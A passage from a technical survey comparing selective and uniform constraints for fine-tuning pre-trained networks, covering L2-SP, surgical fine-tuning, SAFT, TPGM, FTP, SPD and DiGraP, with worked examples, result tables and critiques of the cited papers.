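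Li and colleagues found that freezing the first layers helped considerably with weight decay but not with L2-SP. Weight decay never matched plain L2-SP, however many layers they froze. They recommended uniform L2-SP as the standard baseline because it was simpler than the Fisher version and just as accurate.

### Different penalties for lower and upper layers

Li and colleagues chose tasks fairly close to the data their networks had already seen. Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, fine-tuned an ImageNet network on Caltech and on the harder tasks of recognising car models, aircraft models and textures. Since lower layers tend to hold general features and upper layers specialised ones, they tried applying L2-SP to the lower layers and ordinary weight decay to the rest.

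| Dataset | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained features, frozen | Fine-tuned with weight decay | L2-SP on all pre-trained layers | Best split between L2-SP and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 67.2% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Textures | 66.8% | 74.6% | 77.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Cars | 92.7% | 64.2% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Aircraft | 88.8% | 59.9% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.9% |

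Uniform L2-SP slightly hurt performance on cars and aircraft and improved it on Caltech. The paper's text lists textures among the datasets where it hurt, but the published figures show a one-point gain. Splitting the network removed the harm on cars and aircraft but did not clearly beat weight decay, since the remaining differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On Caltech, applying L2-SP to every pre-trained layer worked best.

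The best settings for cars and aircraft used no L2-SP. They gave the lowest eight layers a learning rate of 0.01 and most of the others 0.025. This reached 94.9% on cars and, with two upper blocks restarted from random weights, 94.5% on aircraft. Using a lower learning rate for some layers is itself a mild selective constraint, since it slows their change without anchoring them to their pre-trained values.

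Plested and colleagues suggest a way to predict whether L2-SP will help on a dataset. They compare a network trained from scratch with one in which only a new output layer is trained on frozen pre-trained features. On Caltech and textures, the frozen features did better by 16 and 8 points, and L2-SP helped. On cars and aircraft, the network trained from scratch did better by almost 30 points, and L2-SP didn't help. The rule is plausible, but it rests on four datasets, and training a network from scratch takes a lot of compute just to choose a penalty.

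### Freezing everything except one block

If the pre-trained features suit one new task and not another, perhaps the layers that need to change differ too. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this by fine-tuning one block of layers at a time and freezing the others. They sorted the changes between the old and new data into three types, and the best block followed the type:

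- When the images themselves change, for example through added noise or blur, tuning the first block works best.
- When the classes stay the same but contain different things, such as other kinds of vegetable, a middle block works best.
- When the link between image and label changes, the last layer works best. In one such test, they renumbered the ten CIFAR-10 classes in reverse order.

They fine-tuned on a small labelled sample of the changed data and tested on more of that data, so they measured ID accuracy as the term is used here. The experiments show which layers learn best from few examples, but they don't directly measure forgetting.

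The right part of a network to freeze can change from case to case, as the two-input network that illustrated feature distortion shows. Its feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and its head is v. Suppose x₂ was absent from pre-training, leaving b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and v = 1, while the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The fine-tuning examples contain only x₂. If all the parameters train, b₂ and v rise together and stop at about 0.79 and 1.27. The network is then correct on x₂ but outputs 1.27 instead of 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. If the head is frozen, b₂ rises to 1 and every output is correct. In the earlier example, the right choice was to freeze the features and train the head. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version for two-layer linear networks, in which training only the first layer reaches zero loss and training both layers never does.

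They also added noise to one block of a trained image classifier's weights. When the noise was in the first block, retraining only that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. Tuning part of the network also beat tuning all of it on less artificial datasets, though the best part to tune differed. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, tuning only the input layer reached 95.6%, against 92.3% for the whole network and 87.5% for the last three blocks. On satellite photos from different regions and years, tuning the last three blocks reached 44.9%, against 38.9% for the whole network and 36.0% for the input layer, barely above the 35.5% of the model before any fine-tuning.

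Choosing the block by trial takes one fine-tuning run per block, plus labelled data to compare the results. Lee and colleagues tried two criteria that need less computation. Both are computed for each tensor from the gradients during fine-tuning, so they are borderline cases of choosing before training. Auto-RGN (relative gradient norm) divides the size of a tensor's gradient by the size of its weights, ‖g‖/‖θ‖. Once per epoch, it rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each tensor's learning rate by its ratio. Auto-SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) divides the square of the average gradient by the gradient's variance and freezes the tensors that fall below a threshold.

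| Change in the data | Dataset | All layers | Best block, by trial | Auto-RGN | Auto-SNR | L1 pull toward θ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | CIFAR-C | 79.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% | 80.9% | 81.7% |
| Image | ImageNet-C | 50.7% | 51.6% | 51.2% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
| Subgroup | Living-17 | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Subgroup | Entity-30 | 79.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Label | CIFAR-Flip | 85.9% | 93.8% | 87.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
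| Label | Waterbirds | 88.0% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| Label | CelebA | 82.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 82.6% |

Averaged over the seven datasets, choosing the block by trial gained 2.8 points over training all layers, while Auto-RGN gained 0.8. Auto-SNR was usually worse than no selection and failed badly on the reversed labels. Much of the benefit of surgical fine-tuning therefore depends on information that these gradient measures don't capture. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of freezing to the scarcity of new data, and say that training more layers should help when data are plentiful.

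The L1 column uses a penalty that did poorly for Li and colleagues, but Lee and colleagues report that it consistently beat an L2 penalty. Lee and colleagues trained with Adam, while Li and colleagues used momentum. The difference in optimizer may explain the disagreement, but neither group tested that.

### Freeing one weight in a thousand

A block is a coarse unit. *SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) selects single weights instead. Before fine-tuning, it averages the gradient of the new loss over all the fine-tuning examples. It then frees the 0.1% of weights whose average gradient is largest in absolute size and resets all the others to θ0 after every training step.

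The score resembles EWC's but differs in two ways. SAFT averages the gradients before taking their size, whereas EWC's Fisher information averages their squares. A weight whose gradient is +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half scores 0 under SAFT, because the gradients cancel, but 1 under EWC. More importantly, SAFT uses the new data to choose which weights to free, whereas EWC uses the old data to choose which to hold. SAFT's protection of the old abilities therefore has to come mostly from freeing so few weights.

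Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 16 images per ImageNet class. They tested it on ImageNet and four variants, including sketches and artistic renderings.

| Method | Weights trained | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | none | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 149.6 million | 71.6% | 56.2% |
| LP-FT | 87.2 million | 71.7% | 54.1% |
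| SAFT | 0.15 million | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Random 0.1% of weights | about 0.15 million | 68.8% | 58.4% |
| 0.1% of weights with the smallest values | about 0.15 million | 67.6% | 57.5% |

Full fine-tuning lowered OOD accuracy, and SAFT raised it by four points. Training a random 0.1% of the weights beat full fine-tuning by more than two OOD points, so a good part of SAFT's advantage over full fine-tuning comes from moving few weights. Choosing the weights by gradient instead added another three OOD points and improved ID accuracy by four. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a larger share, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell.

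SAFT also kept more of CLIP's ability on other tasks. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the models classified images from ten other datasets, from flowers to satellite images. CLIP had averaged 64.9% on these, full fine-tuning lowered the average to 61.7%, and SAFT raised it to 66.7%.

Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) argue in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* that training all of CLIP on a few images need not go wrong. On 11 datasets, with three versions of CLIP and between 1 and 16 images per class, they found that full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent beat SAFT, LoRA and several other methods that train few parameters. With Adam at the same learning rate, full fine-tuning collapsed.

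Adam does poorly here because it divides each weight's update by an estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. With only a handful of images, the estimate is too low, so the steps are too large. On three datasets, Adam's first step was between 82 and 213 times as large as that of plain gradient descent. When Mrabah and colleagues lowered Adam's learning rate so that its first step matched that of plain gradient descent, its average accuracy on six datasets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%. Plain gradient descent averaged 74.9%.

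Their remedy applies uniformly to every weight, and plain gradient descent stays close to θ0 because its steps are small. This weakens the case for selecting parameters when the aim is accuracy on the new task, since any method that trains less looks better when compared with badly tuned full fine-tuning. But it doesn't explain away SAFT's OOD results. Mrabah and colleagues tested on images from the same datasets they trained on, and Nguyen and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times lower, at which full fine-tuning reached a respectable 71.6% on ImageNet and still lost OOD accuracy.

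### Robustness in the first layers

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that calls for training the early layers and freezing the late ones, the reverse of the usual advice. The paper studies adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to fool a model. Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images makes it resistant to these attacks but lowers its accuracy on normal images.

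To find which parts of a fine-tuned model provide its resistance to attacks, Nie and colleagues took the original CLIP and replaced its parts, starting from the input, with the matching parts of a model fine-tuned on attacked images. On Caltech, the original CLIP got 0% right under a standard set of attacks. Replacing the input layer alone raised this to 55.0%, and also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little. On photos of flowers, which the fine-tuning data hadn't targeted, replacing more layers gradually lowered both resistance and accuracy on normal images.

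The two early parts work like a filter. The new input layer suppresses fine detail, which contains much of the adversarial noise, and the new attention part responds almost the same way to every image. Its outputs for a random image and a blank white one had a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

Nie and colleagues then froze all of CLIP's weights and imitated this behaviour by blurring the input and adding a fixed signal in the first block. After learning the signal from 2,000 images, the model averaged 67.0% on normal images and 57.2% under attack over 16 datasets. The model fine-tuned on all 1.28 million ImageNet images got 56.2% and 52.8%. These results support leaving the deep layers unchanged, although they don't test fine-tuning only the early ones. They also agree with what Lee and colleagues found for noise and blur, since an attack changes the image itself.

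### Choosing without knowing the shift

All these fixed choices depend on how the new data differ from the old, which is often unknown beforehand. Someone who expects blurry images but gets changed labels will freeze the layer that needs updating. The problem is worse for OOD accuracy, because the fine-tuning data may contain no information about the later conditions.

When some data from the new conditions exist, it may be possible to measure which parts of a model need to change. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They fine-tuned one region of each model at a time and recorded how far its weights moved relative to their size. In all five models, a change in the scene's appearance mostly required adjusting the vision encoder. Reworded instructions required adjusting the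 language part, and new objects required adjusting the vision encoder and the part that outputs actions.

They then tried to predict this without any fine-tuning, using ten unlabelled observations and no information about what had changed. Their method compares each region's activity on the new data with a stored summary of its activity on familiar data, and weights the difference by the region's Fisher information. When the new data are too unfamiliar for that comparison, it uses gradients computed from the model's own predictions. Its ranking of the regions had a median correlation of 0.91 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match.

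Regions with high scores got larger LoRA additions, and regions with very low scores stayed frozen. On a real robot arm given reworded instructions, this method succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts with 0.04% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, which succeeded in 22. In five new scenes without further training, it succeeded in 11 to 23 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 to 11 for full fine-tuning. It outperformed LoRA additions of equal size in every region mainly when the total number of trainable parameters was small.

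A diagnostic can also look useful when it isn't. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) used a diagnostic to pick three of a network's seven groups of layers for correction, and the model improved. The paper also tested all 35 possible choices of three groups, and the diagnostic's choice ranked 11th. The best and worst choices differed by only about 0.4 percentage points, so choosing well could make little difference. Few papers on layer selection include such a check, though Nguyen and colleagues' random 0.1% serves a similar purpose.

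A choice that is correct before training may become wrong during it. Mrabah and colleagues trained with one image per class and checked at several points whether each block's next step would lower the loss on the full training set. Early on, many blocks could safely have taken larger steps. Later the gains shrank, and some steps became harmful, at different times for different blocks. On satellite images, steps in the middle vision blocks kept helping. On textures, steps in several text blocks helped at the start but were harmful near the end, so a list of blocks drawn up before training would have become wrong.

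## How can the choice be made during training?

One research group has proposed four rules that adjust their constraints during training. TPGM and FTP learn how far each layer may move from its pre-trained values. SPD replaces the learned limit with a test at every step, and DiGraP changes the gradient itself. All four rules use only data from the new task. Junjiao Tian and Zsolt Kira co-wrote all four papers, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation.

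### Learning a radius for each layer

Projection needs a radius, and layers differ in how far they should move. Finding a separate radius for each layer by trial is impractical, since five candidate values for each of 50 layers make 5⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁵. *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) introduced TPGM, which learns the radii during training.

TPGM works on a problem with two levels. On the lower level, the weights minimise the loss on the training data while each layer stays inside its radius. On the upper level, the radii minimise the resulting model's loss on held-out examples of the new task. An exact solution would take a full training run for every setting of the radii, so TPGM alternates between the levels:

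1. It takes an ordinary optimizer step on a training batch, ignoring the radii.
2. It freezes the result, projects a temporary copy onto the current radii and measures the copy's loss on a held-out batch. Gradient descent then adjusts the radii to lower that loss.
3. It projects the weights from the first step onto the new radii.

Gradient descent can adjust a radius γ just as it adjusts a weight. When a tensor lies outside its ball, projection moves it to θ0 + γu, where θ0 is its pre-trained value and u is the unit vector pointing from θ0 toward the tensor. A small increase in γ moves the projected tensor the same distance along u, so the slope of the loss with respect to γ is g·u, the inner product of u and the loss gradient g at the projected tensor.

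Suppose a tensor of two weights has moved (0.03, 0.04) from θ0, which puts it on the surface of a ball of radius 0.05, and the gradient there is (0.2, 0.1). Then u is (0.6, 0.8) and the slope is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.2. Widening the ball would raise the loss, so gradient descent shrinks the ball.

TPGM sets its radii using held-out data because the optimizer has just taken a step to lower the loss on the training batch. The full step would usually have the lowest loss on that same batch, so the radii would tend to grow until they had no effect.

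The second stage takes a lot of extra compute. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* reports that when a ResNet-50 is learning to classify DomainNet photos, an ordinary training step takes 0.35 seconds and a TPGM step takes 0.80 seconds. Over 100,000 steps, ordinary training takes about 10 hours and TPGM about 22. TPGM also tended to learn radii that were too small, which made the model underfit, so the method needed an extra term to counteract this.

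### Reusing the training gradient

FTP, the method that *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* introduces, removes the held-out batch and the separate loop. Every training step already computes a gradient on a new batch, at weights that the previous step projected. FTP uses this gradient twice, once to update the weights and once to judge the radius from the step before. With the L2 norm, the slope for a layer's radius would be

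∇γ = g·(θ′ − θ0) / ‖θ′ − θ0‖

where g is the current gradient and θ′ is the layer as it stood just before the previous projection. FTP itself measures distance differently. It adds up the absolute changes in each row of a weight matrix and applies the layer's radius to every row, so the actual formula is a sum of such terms over the rows.

An Adam-type optimizer then updates the radius, and FTP projects the current weights onto it. Strictly, the new radius should apply to the previous step's weights, since the slope was computed from them. FTP skips this correction on the assumption that the radius changes little between steps. Adam's averaging makes this assumption reasonable.

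This cut the time per step to 0.51 seconds in the same test, 36% less than TPGM but still 46% more than ordinary fine-tuning. L2-SP took 0.46 seconds, so learning a separate limit for each layer took only a little longer than applying a uniform penalty.

Two consecutive training batches contain different examples, so the second is a fair check on the update computed from the first. After one pass through the dataset, however, the model has trained on every example, so a training batch can no longer reveal that the model has started to memorise them, whereas held-out data could.

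FTP can also underfit. To counter this, it multiplies the slope by a factor κ between 0 and 1 whenever the slope is positive, which is when the radius would shrink. At κ = 1, the default, radii shrink as readily as they grow, while at κ = 0 they never shrink. Even at κ = 0, the method restrains the model, because every radius starts near zero, at 10⁻⁸, and has to grow. The FTP paper recommends lowering κ only if the model underfits, and its best results on some image tasks required κ = 0.

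The researchers tested FTP on ten image-classification tasks in sequence, resetting it after each task and using the latest weights as the new θ0. FTP still learned tighter limits for the later tasks, though none of its settings required this.

FTP is a hyper-optimizer, a method that tunes an optimizer's settings by gradient descent during training. The simplest case is tuning the learning rate α. If the last update was −αg₁ and the gradient is now g₂, the slope of the loss with respect to α is −g₂·g₁. A hyper-optimizer therefore raises α when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that their dot product is positive, and lowers it when the dot product is negative. Applying the same calculation to the strength of L2-SP gives SPD.

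### Selective Projection Decay, step by step

Tian and colleagues had two complaints about FTP. It needs a second optimizer with settings of its own, and the limits it learns can be too strong, with no intuitive way to adjust them. SPD has no radii to learn and adds a few lines to Adam. At every step it does the following for each tensor:

1. Compute the gradient g of the new task's loss at the current weights θ.
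2. Compute c = −g·(θ − θ0).
3. Take the ordinary Adam step, which gives θ′.
4. If c is negative, pull the tensor back: θ ← θ′ − λr(θ′ − θ0). Otherwise keep θ′.

The ratio r depends on the drift before the step, γ_(t−1) = ‖θ − θ0‖, and the drift after it, γ_t = ‖θ′ − θ0‖:

r = max(0, γ_t − γ_(t−1)) / γ_t

The ratio r is the share of the new drift that the latest step added. If the step brought the tensor closer to θ0, r is zero and nothing happens, whatever the sign of c.

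For the earlier tensor, with displacement (0.03, 0.04) and gradient (0.2, 0.1), the inner product is 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.01, so c is −0.01 and the test triggers. Gradient descent would move the tensor back toward θ0. But Adam's momentum still contains earlier gradients that pointed the other way, and it could carry the tensor out to (0.036, 0.048). The drift would then grow from 0.05 to 0.06, so r = 0.01/0.06 = 1/6. With λ = 1, SPD removes a sixth of the displacement and returns the tensor to (0.03, 0.04), with a drift of 0.05. With λ = 2, it removes a third and leaves the tensor at (0.024, 0.032), with a drift of 0.04.

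The general result is simple. After the pull, the drift is

γ_t − λ(γ_t − γ_(t−1))

so λ is the share of the step's outward growth that SPD takes back. At λ = 0 there is no constraint, at 0.5 the tensor keeps half the growth, and at 1 it keeps none. Above 1 the tensor ends up closer to θ0 than before the step. A λ larger than 1/r would carry the tensor through θ0 and out the other side, but at normal settings this could happen only in the first few steps, when one step can add a large part of the total drift.

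Tian and colleagues recommend starting at λ = 1. They used 1 for DomainNet, 1.4 for ImageNet and 2.2 for a task that labels every pixel of an image, and chose the last two by ID accuracy on validation data.

This makes SPD's λ easier to set than L2-SP's. In one DomainNet experiment, which fine-tuned CLIP on clip art, the drift was 0.59 with no constraint. L2-SP barely changed the drift until λ reached about 0.0001. The drift was 0.34 at λ = 0.001 and 0.03 at λ = 0.1, where the model could hardly learn the task. With SPD, the drift fell gradually, to 0.48 at λ = 0.5, 0.36 at 1.1 and 0.31 at 2.1, and ID accuracy stayed near 80%.

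SPD needs no extra batch, but it must keep a copy of the pre-trained weights. For a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, the copy takes 14 gigabytes. L2-SP and projection need the same copy, but fine-tuning with LoRA does not.

### Where the test and the ratio come from

The test follows from treating the strength of L2-SP as something to learn. L2-SP's pull changes the weights by −λα(θ′ − θ0), so a small increase in λ changes them at the rate −α(θ′ − θ0). The next gradient, g, shows how the loss responds to a change in the weights. Multiplying the two gives the slope of the loss with respect to λ:

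−α g·(θ′ − θ0)

If the slope of the loss with respect to λ is negative, a stronger pull would have lowered the loss, so gradient descent would raise λ. If it's positive, gradient descent would lower λ. A hyper-optimizer would use this slope to adjust λ a little at each step. SPD uses only its sign, applying the full pull when the slope is negative and none when it's positive.

The formula contains θ′, the weights before the last pull, but Tian and colleagues use the weights after it in the test to save memory. A pull shortens the displacement without changing its direction, so the sign of the inner product stays the same.

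SPD acts on the current step using a slope that describes the previous step's pull. FTP has the same delay, but its radius is a running average, so no single batch can change it much. SPD's switch is not smoothed and can flip from one batch to the next.

The ratio r comes from the equivalence between L2-SP and projection. When a tensor is outside a ball of radius γ, projecting it onto the ball removes a fraction 1 − γ/‖θ′ − θ0‖ of its displacement. If the radius is the tensor's distance from θ0 before the step, that fraction becomes 1 − γ_(t−1)/γ_t, which is r. With λ = 1, SPD is therefore a projection whose radius resets to that distance at every step, whereas FTP carries its radius over from step to step.

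### A brake on overshoot

SPD pulls a tensor back only when gradient descent on the current batch would move it toward θ0 but the optimizer has moved it farther away. Momentum is the most obvious cause of this mismatch. Adam's running average usually gives the latest gradient a weight of only 10%, so a tensor can keep moving away from θ0 for several steps after its gradient reverses.

It can also happen without momentum. A step at right angles to the displacement lengthens it slightly, as a sideways move from a point on a circle always ends outside the circle. With plain gradient descent, a step of −αg takes the squared drift from ‖θ − θ0‖² to

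‖θ − θ0‖² − 2αg·(θ − θ0) + α²‖g‖²

so the drift grows whenever α‖g‖² is more than twice g·(θ − θ0). For a large tensor with noisy gradients this is common, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other.

When SPD's pull acts, it should help the model fit the new data. In the worked step, the move from (0.03, 0.04) to (0.036, 0.048) raises the loss by about 0.2 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.008 = 0.002. A pull with λ = 1 cancels this increase, and with λ = 2 the loss ends 0.002 below where it started. L2-SP's pull does not always help, because it also acts while the tensor is moving outward to learn the task, and there it raises the training loss. This difference is probably why SPD could use a strong pull in the clip-art experiment without underfitting.

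The estimate is first-order, so it ignores curvature, and it uses the gradient of a single batch, taken before the optimizer's step. It also assumes that the step hasn't changed the direction of the displacement much. These limitations don't matter when steps are small compared with the drift, as they usually are after the start of training.

SPD tests and pulls back each tensor as a whole. Suppose a tensor has two weights, with displacement (0.03, 0.04) and gradient (0.3, −0.1). The inner product is 0.009 − 0.004 = 0.005, so if the tensor has moved outward, the test triggers and SPD pulls both weights back by the same fraction. But the second weight's gradient is negative, so descent would have moved it farther out. Within a tensor, SPD is therefore a uniform constraint, and the weights with the largest products of gradient and displacement determine when it acts.

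Unlike EWC, which marks weights as important, SPD also never marks a tensor as important. It can pull a tensor toward its pre-trained values at one step and leave it alone at the next, so it selects when to constrain as well as which parameters to constrain. If a tensor stores a model's knowledge of French and steady training on English keeps moving it away from its pre-trained values, c stays positive and SPD does not pull it back.

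### Noise and the first steps

At the start of training, the tensor has hardly moved and the displacement says little about a general direction. Tian and colleagues offer a different reading of the test for this stage. After one step, the displacement points along −g₁, so c has the sign of g₂·g₁, as in the learning-rate example. (This is exact for plain gradient descent. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so only the signs of g₁ carry over.)

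They then argue that g₂·g₁ estimates the squared length of the average gradient minus the variance of the gradient, so that a negative value means noise outweighs signal. Their reason for caring about this is a standard result, the descent lemma. For a smooth loss with constant L and a learning rate α, it states that the expected change in the loss after one step is at most

−α(1 − αL/2)‖ḡ‖² + (α²L/2)Var(g)

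where ḡ is the average gradient. A large average gradient promises improvement, and large variance takes some of it away. On this reading, SPD slows the tensors with the least to gain.

The direction of the argument is right, but the threshold is wrong. For two independent batches, the average of g₂·g₁ is exactly ‖ḡ‖², which can't be negative. The variance isn't subtracted from this average, and noise only scatters the result around it. Suppose a tensor has a million weights, and each weight's gradient has independent noise with a variance of 1, for a total variance of a million. With no signal, g₂·g₁ is typically about 1,000 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. If ‖ḡ‖² is 5,000, the product is almost always positive, even though the total variance is 200 times larger. In a big tensor, the early test therefore triggers by chance only when the signal is very faint.

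This makes SPD more tolerant of noise than its derivation suggests. It is also gentler than Lee and colleagues' Auto-SNR, which freezes noisy tensors, because SPD undoes only one step's growth and tests again at the next step.

Once a tensor has learned what it can, noise causes random drift, which a uniform pull limited in Luo and colleagues' work. Under plain gradient descent with pure noise, the gradient is as likely to point one way as the other, so SPD's test triggers at about half the steps. In a tensor with far more weights than the run has steps, almost every random step lengthens the displacement a little. With λ = 1, SPD cancels that growth about half the time, so the squared displacement grows about half as fast and the displacement ends up about 1.4 times smaller.

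In a long run, a uniform pull does better than SPD at λ = 1, because drift levels off under the uniform pull but keeps growing under SPD. At λ = 2, the steps that SPD reverses roughly offset the ones it leaves alone, which should nearly stop the growth. This estimate leaves out momentum, and no paper in this group tests SPD in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so it is at most a guide to the size of the effect.

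### DiGraP and the opposite test

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, treat the two terms of L2-SP, the task loss and the squared distance from θ0, as separate objectives and look for updates that serve both. The gradient of the task loss is g, and the gradient of half the squared distance is θ − θ0. If their inner product is negative, the objectives conflict, because descending the loss increases the distance.

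For such conflicts they borrow a remedy from PCGrad, a method for training one network on several tasks. PCGrad removes the part of one task's gradient that works against another task. DiGraP does the same to the loss gradient, tensor by tensor. When g·(θ − θ0) is negative, it replaces g with

g − ω [g·(θ − θ0) / ‖θ − θ0‖²] (θ − θ0)

Without ω, the term after the minus sign is the part of g that lies along the displacement. ω, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that part to remove. When the inner product is zero or positive, DiGraP leaves the gradient unchanged.

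Suppose the displacement is again (0.03, 0.04), but the gradient is reversed to (−0.2, −0.1). Their inner product is −0.01, so SPD computes a positive c and applies no pull, while DiGraP's test triggers. With ω = 1, DiGraP removes the part of the gradient along the displacement, (−0.12, −0.16), and leaves (−0.08, 0.06), perpendicular to the displacement. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 then increases the drift from 0.050 to 0.051, compared with 0.071 without DiGraP.

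But this constraint slows learning. To first order, the full step lowers the loss by 0.005, while the changed step lowers it by only 0.001. The slowdown is greatest for a tensor that has been moving straight in the direction that improves task performance, since nearly all of its gradient then lies along the displacement. SPD acts when pulling a tensor back toward its pre-trained values lowers the training loss, whereas DiGraP acts when doing so gives up some of the improvement.

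With Adam, DiGraP's final step may not be at right angles to the displacement, because DiGraP changes the gradient before Adam averages and rescales it. SPD avoids this by pulling the tensor back after Adam's step.

#### A contradiction in the paper

In the DiGraP paper, the text, diagram and method summary all apply the projection when the inner product is negative. The pseudocode reverses this test, applying the projection when the inner product is positive and leaving the gradient unchanged when it is negative.

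The formula shows which version makes sense. Adding a multiple of θ − θ0 to the gradient, as L2-SP does, pulls the weights toward θ0 if the multiple is positive and pushes them away if it's negative. In DiGraP's formula the multiple is

−ω g·(θ − θ0) / ‖θ − θ0‖²

which is positive only when the inner product is negative. (The paper prints the squared length of g in the denominator here, but its own projection formula requires that of θ − θ0.)

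The pseudocode's version would keep a model from returning to its pre-trained weights. With a gradient of (0.2, 0.1) and a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step reduces the drift from 0.050 to 0.032. With the reversed branches and ω = 1, the drift would stay at about 0.051. The text's version is clearly the intended one, and the pseudocode is most likely a misprint, though the formulas alone don't show which branches the experiments used.

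#### Learning the strength

Applying the full projection from the start would hold a model back when it has hardly begun to learn. Huang and colleagues therefore let training set ω. It starts at 0, and a hyper-optimizer updates it with the slope

α g_t·p

where g_t is the current gradient and p is the part of the previous gradient that lay along the displacement. The user chooses only μ, the learning rate for ω.

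This slope makes DiGraP more similar to SPD than their opposite tests suggest. Suppose that descent led outward at the previous step, so p points inward. If descent still leads outward, the slope is positive and ω falls. If the gradient has reversed, which triggers SPD, the slope is negative and ω rises. A tensor whose gradient keeps pointing the same way therefore moves freely under both methods, with ω near 0 in DiGraP. When the gradient reverses, SPD pulls the tensor back immediately, while DiGraP raises ω, which shortens later outward steps.

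In the experiments, the average ω rose from 0 and levelled off by the end of training, and larger values of μ gave a larger ω. The results changed little as μ varied from 0.01 to 100. Letting ω change during training gave an average OOD accuracy of 61.2%, slightly better than the 60.1% to 60.8% from three fixed values.

Huang and colleagues also plotted the strength of the resulting pull on each layer of a model that reads images and text. The pull was weaker on the early vision layers than on the later ones, and about equal across the language layers. They suggest that the weak pull lets the early layers preserve basic visual features. This seems backwards, since a weaker pull leaves a layer freer to change. The pattern fits better with Gouk and colleagues' suggestion that early layers may need more room when the look of the images changes. The plotted strength is also divided by the squared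 drift, so a layer that has barely moved can show a large value even if DiGraP removes little of its gradient.

### Changes that none of the rules hold back

FTP, SPD and DiGraP all use the sign of g·(θ − θ0), which shows whether a descent step on the current batch would move the parameters toward θ0 or away from it.

| Inner product g·(θ − θ0) | Descent leads | FTP | SPD | DiGraP, text and formula | DiGraP, pseudocode |
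|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | toward θ0 | shrinks the radius, unless κ is 0 | takes back the step's outward growth | no change | weakens the return toward θ0 |
| Negative | away from θ0 | widens the radius | no pull | removes part of the outward step | no change |

FTP and SPD tighten the constraint for the same sign. DiGraP is triggered by the opposite sign, but the strength of its constraint responds to the same kind of reversal.

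Because these methods all rely on the new task's gradient, they can fail to hold back the shortcut in the earlier example. Suppose the useful change and the shortcut are in separate tensors. Until a change is complete, every descent step moves its tensor farther from the pre-trained value, so SPD applies no pull, FTP's radius widens, and DiGraP's ω stays at 0. Given small steps, no noise and enough training time, both changes are completed, and the test loss is 0.50, the same as with no constraint.

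Putting both changes in one tensor makes no difference, because both contribute to the inner product with the same sign. TPGM's held-out examples wouldn't help either, since they come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcut. In contrast, a uniform penalty reduced the test loss to 0.06 when the useful direction was steeper.

So if these rules improve OOD accuracy, the improvement must come from something the example leaves out, such as random drift, overshoot or a limited number of training steps. Those may account for much of the movement in a real network. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on each of six kinds of DomainNet images, the SPD models drifted a third to a half as much as models trained with AdamW. This suggests that a large part of ordinary drift doesn't steadily improve performance on the new task, so a model could avoid it and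 learn the task just as well.

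## Do selective constraints beat uniform ones in image tasks?

SPD had 3 to 11 points higher OOD accuracy than L2-SP in every image test that Tian and colleagues ran. In their most informative test, the two methods moved the weights equally far.

The table shows runs from the clip-art experiment mentioned earlier, in which CLIP was fine-tuned for 30 epochs (passes through the training pictures) at many strengths of L2-SP and SPD. It pairs runs with the closest drift. ID accuracy is measured on other clip art, and OOD accuracy is the average over photos, sketches, paintings and quick doodles.

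| L2-SP: drift | L2-SP: OOD | L2-SP: ID | SPD: drift | SPD: OOD | SPD: ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (no constraint) | 41.3% | 79.9% | 0.59 (no constraint) | 41.3% | 79.9% |
| 0.53 | 41.3% | 79.8% | 0.54 | 41.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.46 | 40.5% | 79.3% | 0.48 | 41.8% | 79.9% |
| 0.39 | 41.8% | 79.3% | 0.42 | 44.2% | 79.6% |
| 0.34 | 41.1% | 78.9% | 0.34 | 45.3% | 80.7% |

Matching the drift matters because SPD usually leaves the weights closer to θ0 than L2-SP does. If an SPD model drifted less and scored better, the shorter distance alone might explain the gain, and a stronger uniform constraint would do just as well. But when both models had a drift of 0.34, the SPD model was still 4.1 points better on OOD pictures and 1.8 points better on clip art, so a shorter distance can't explain the gain.

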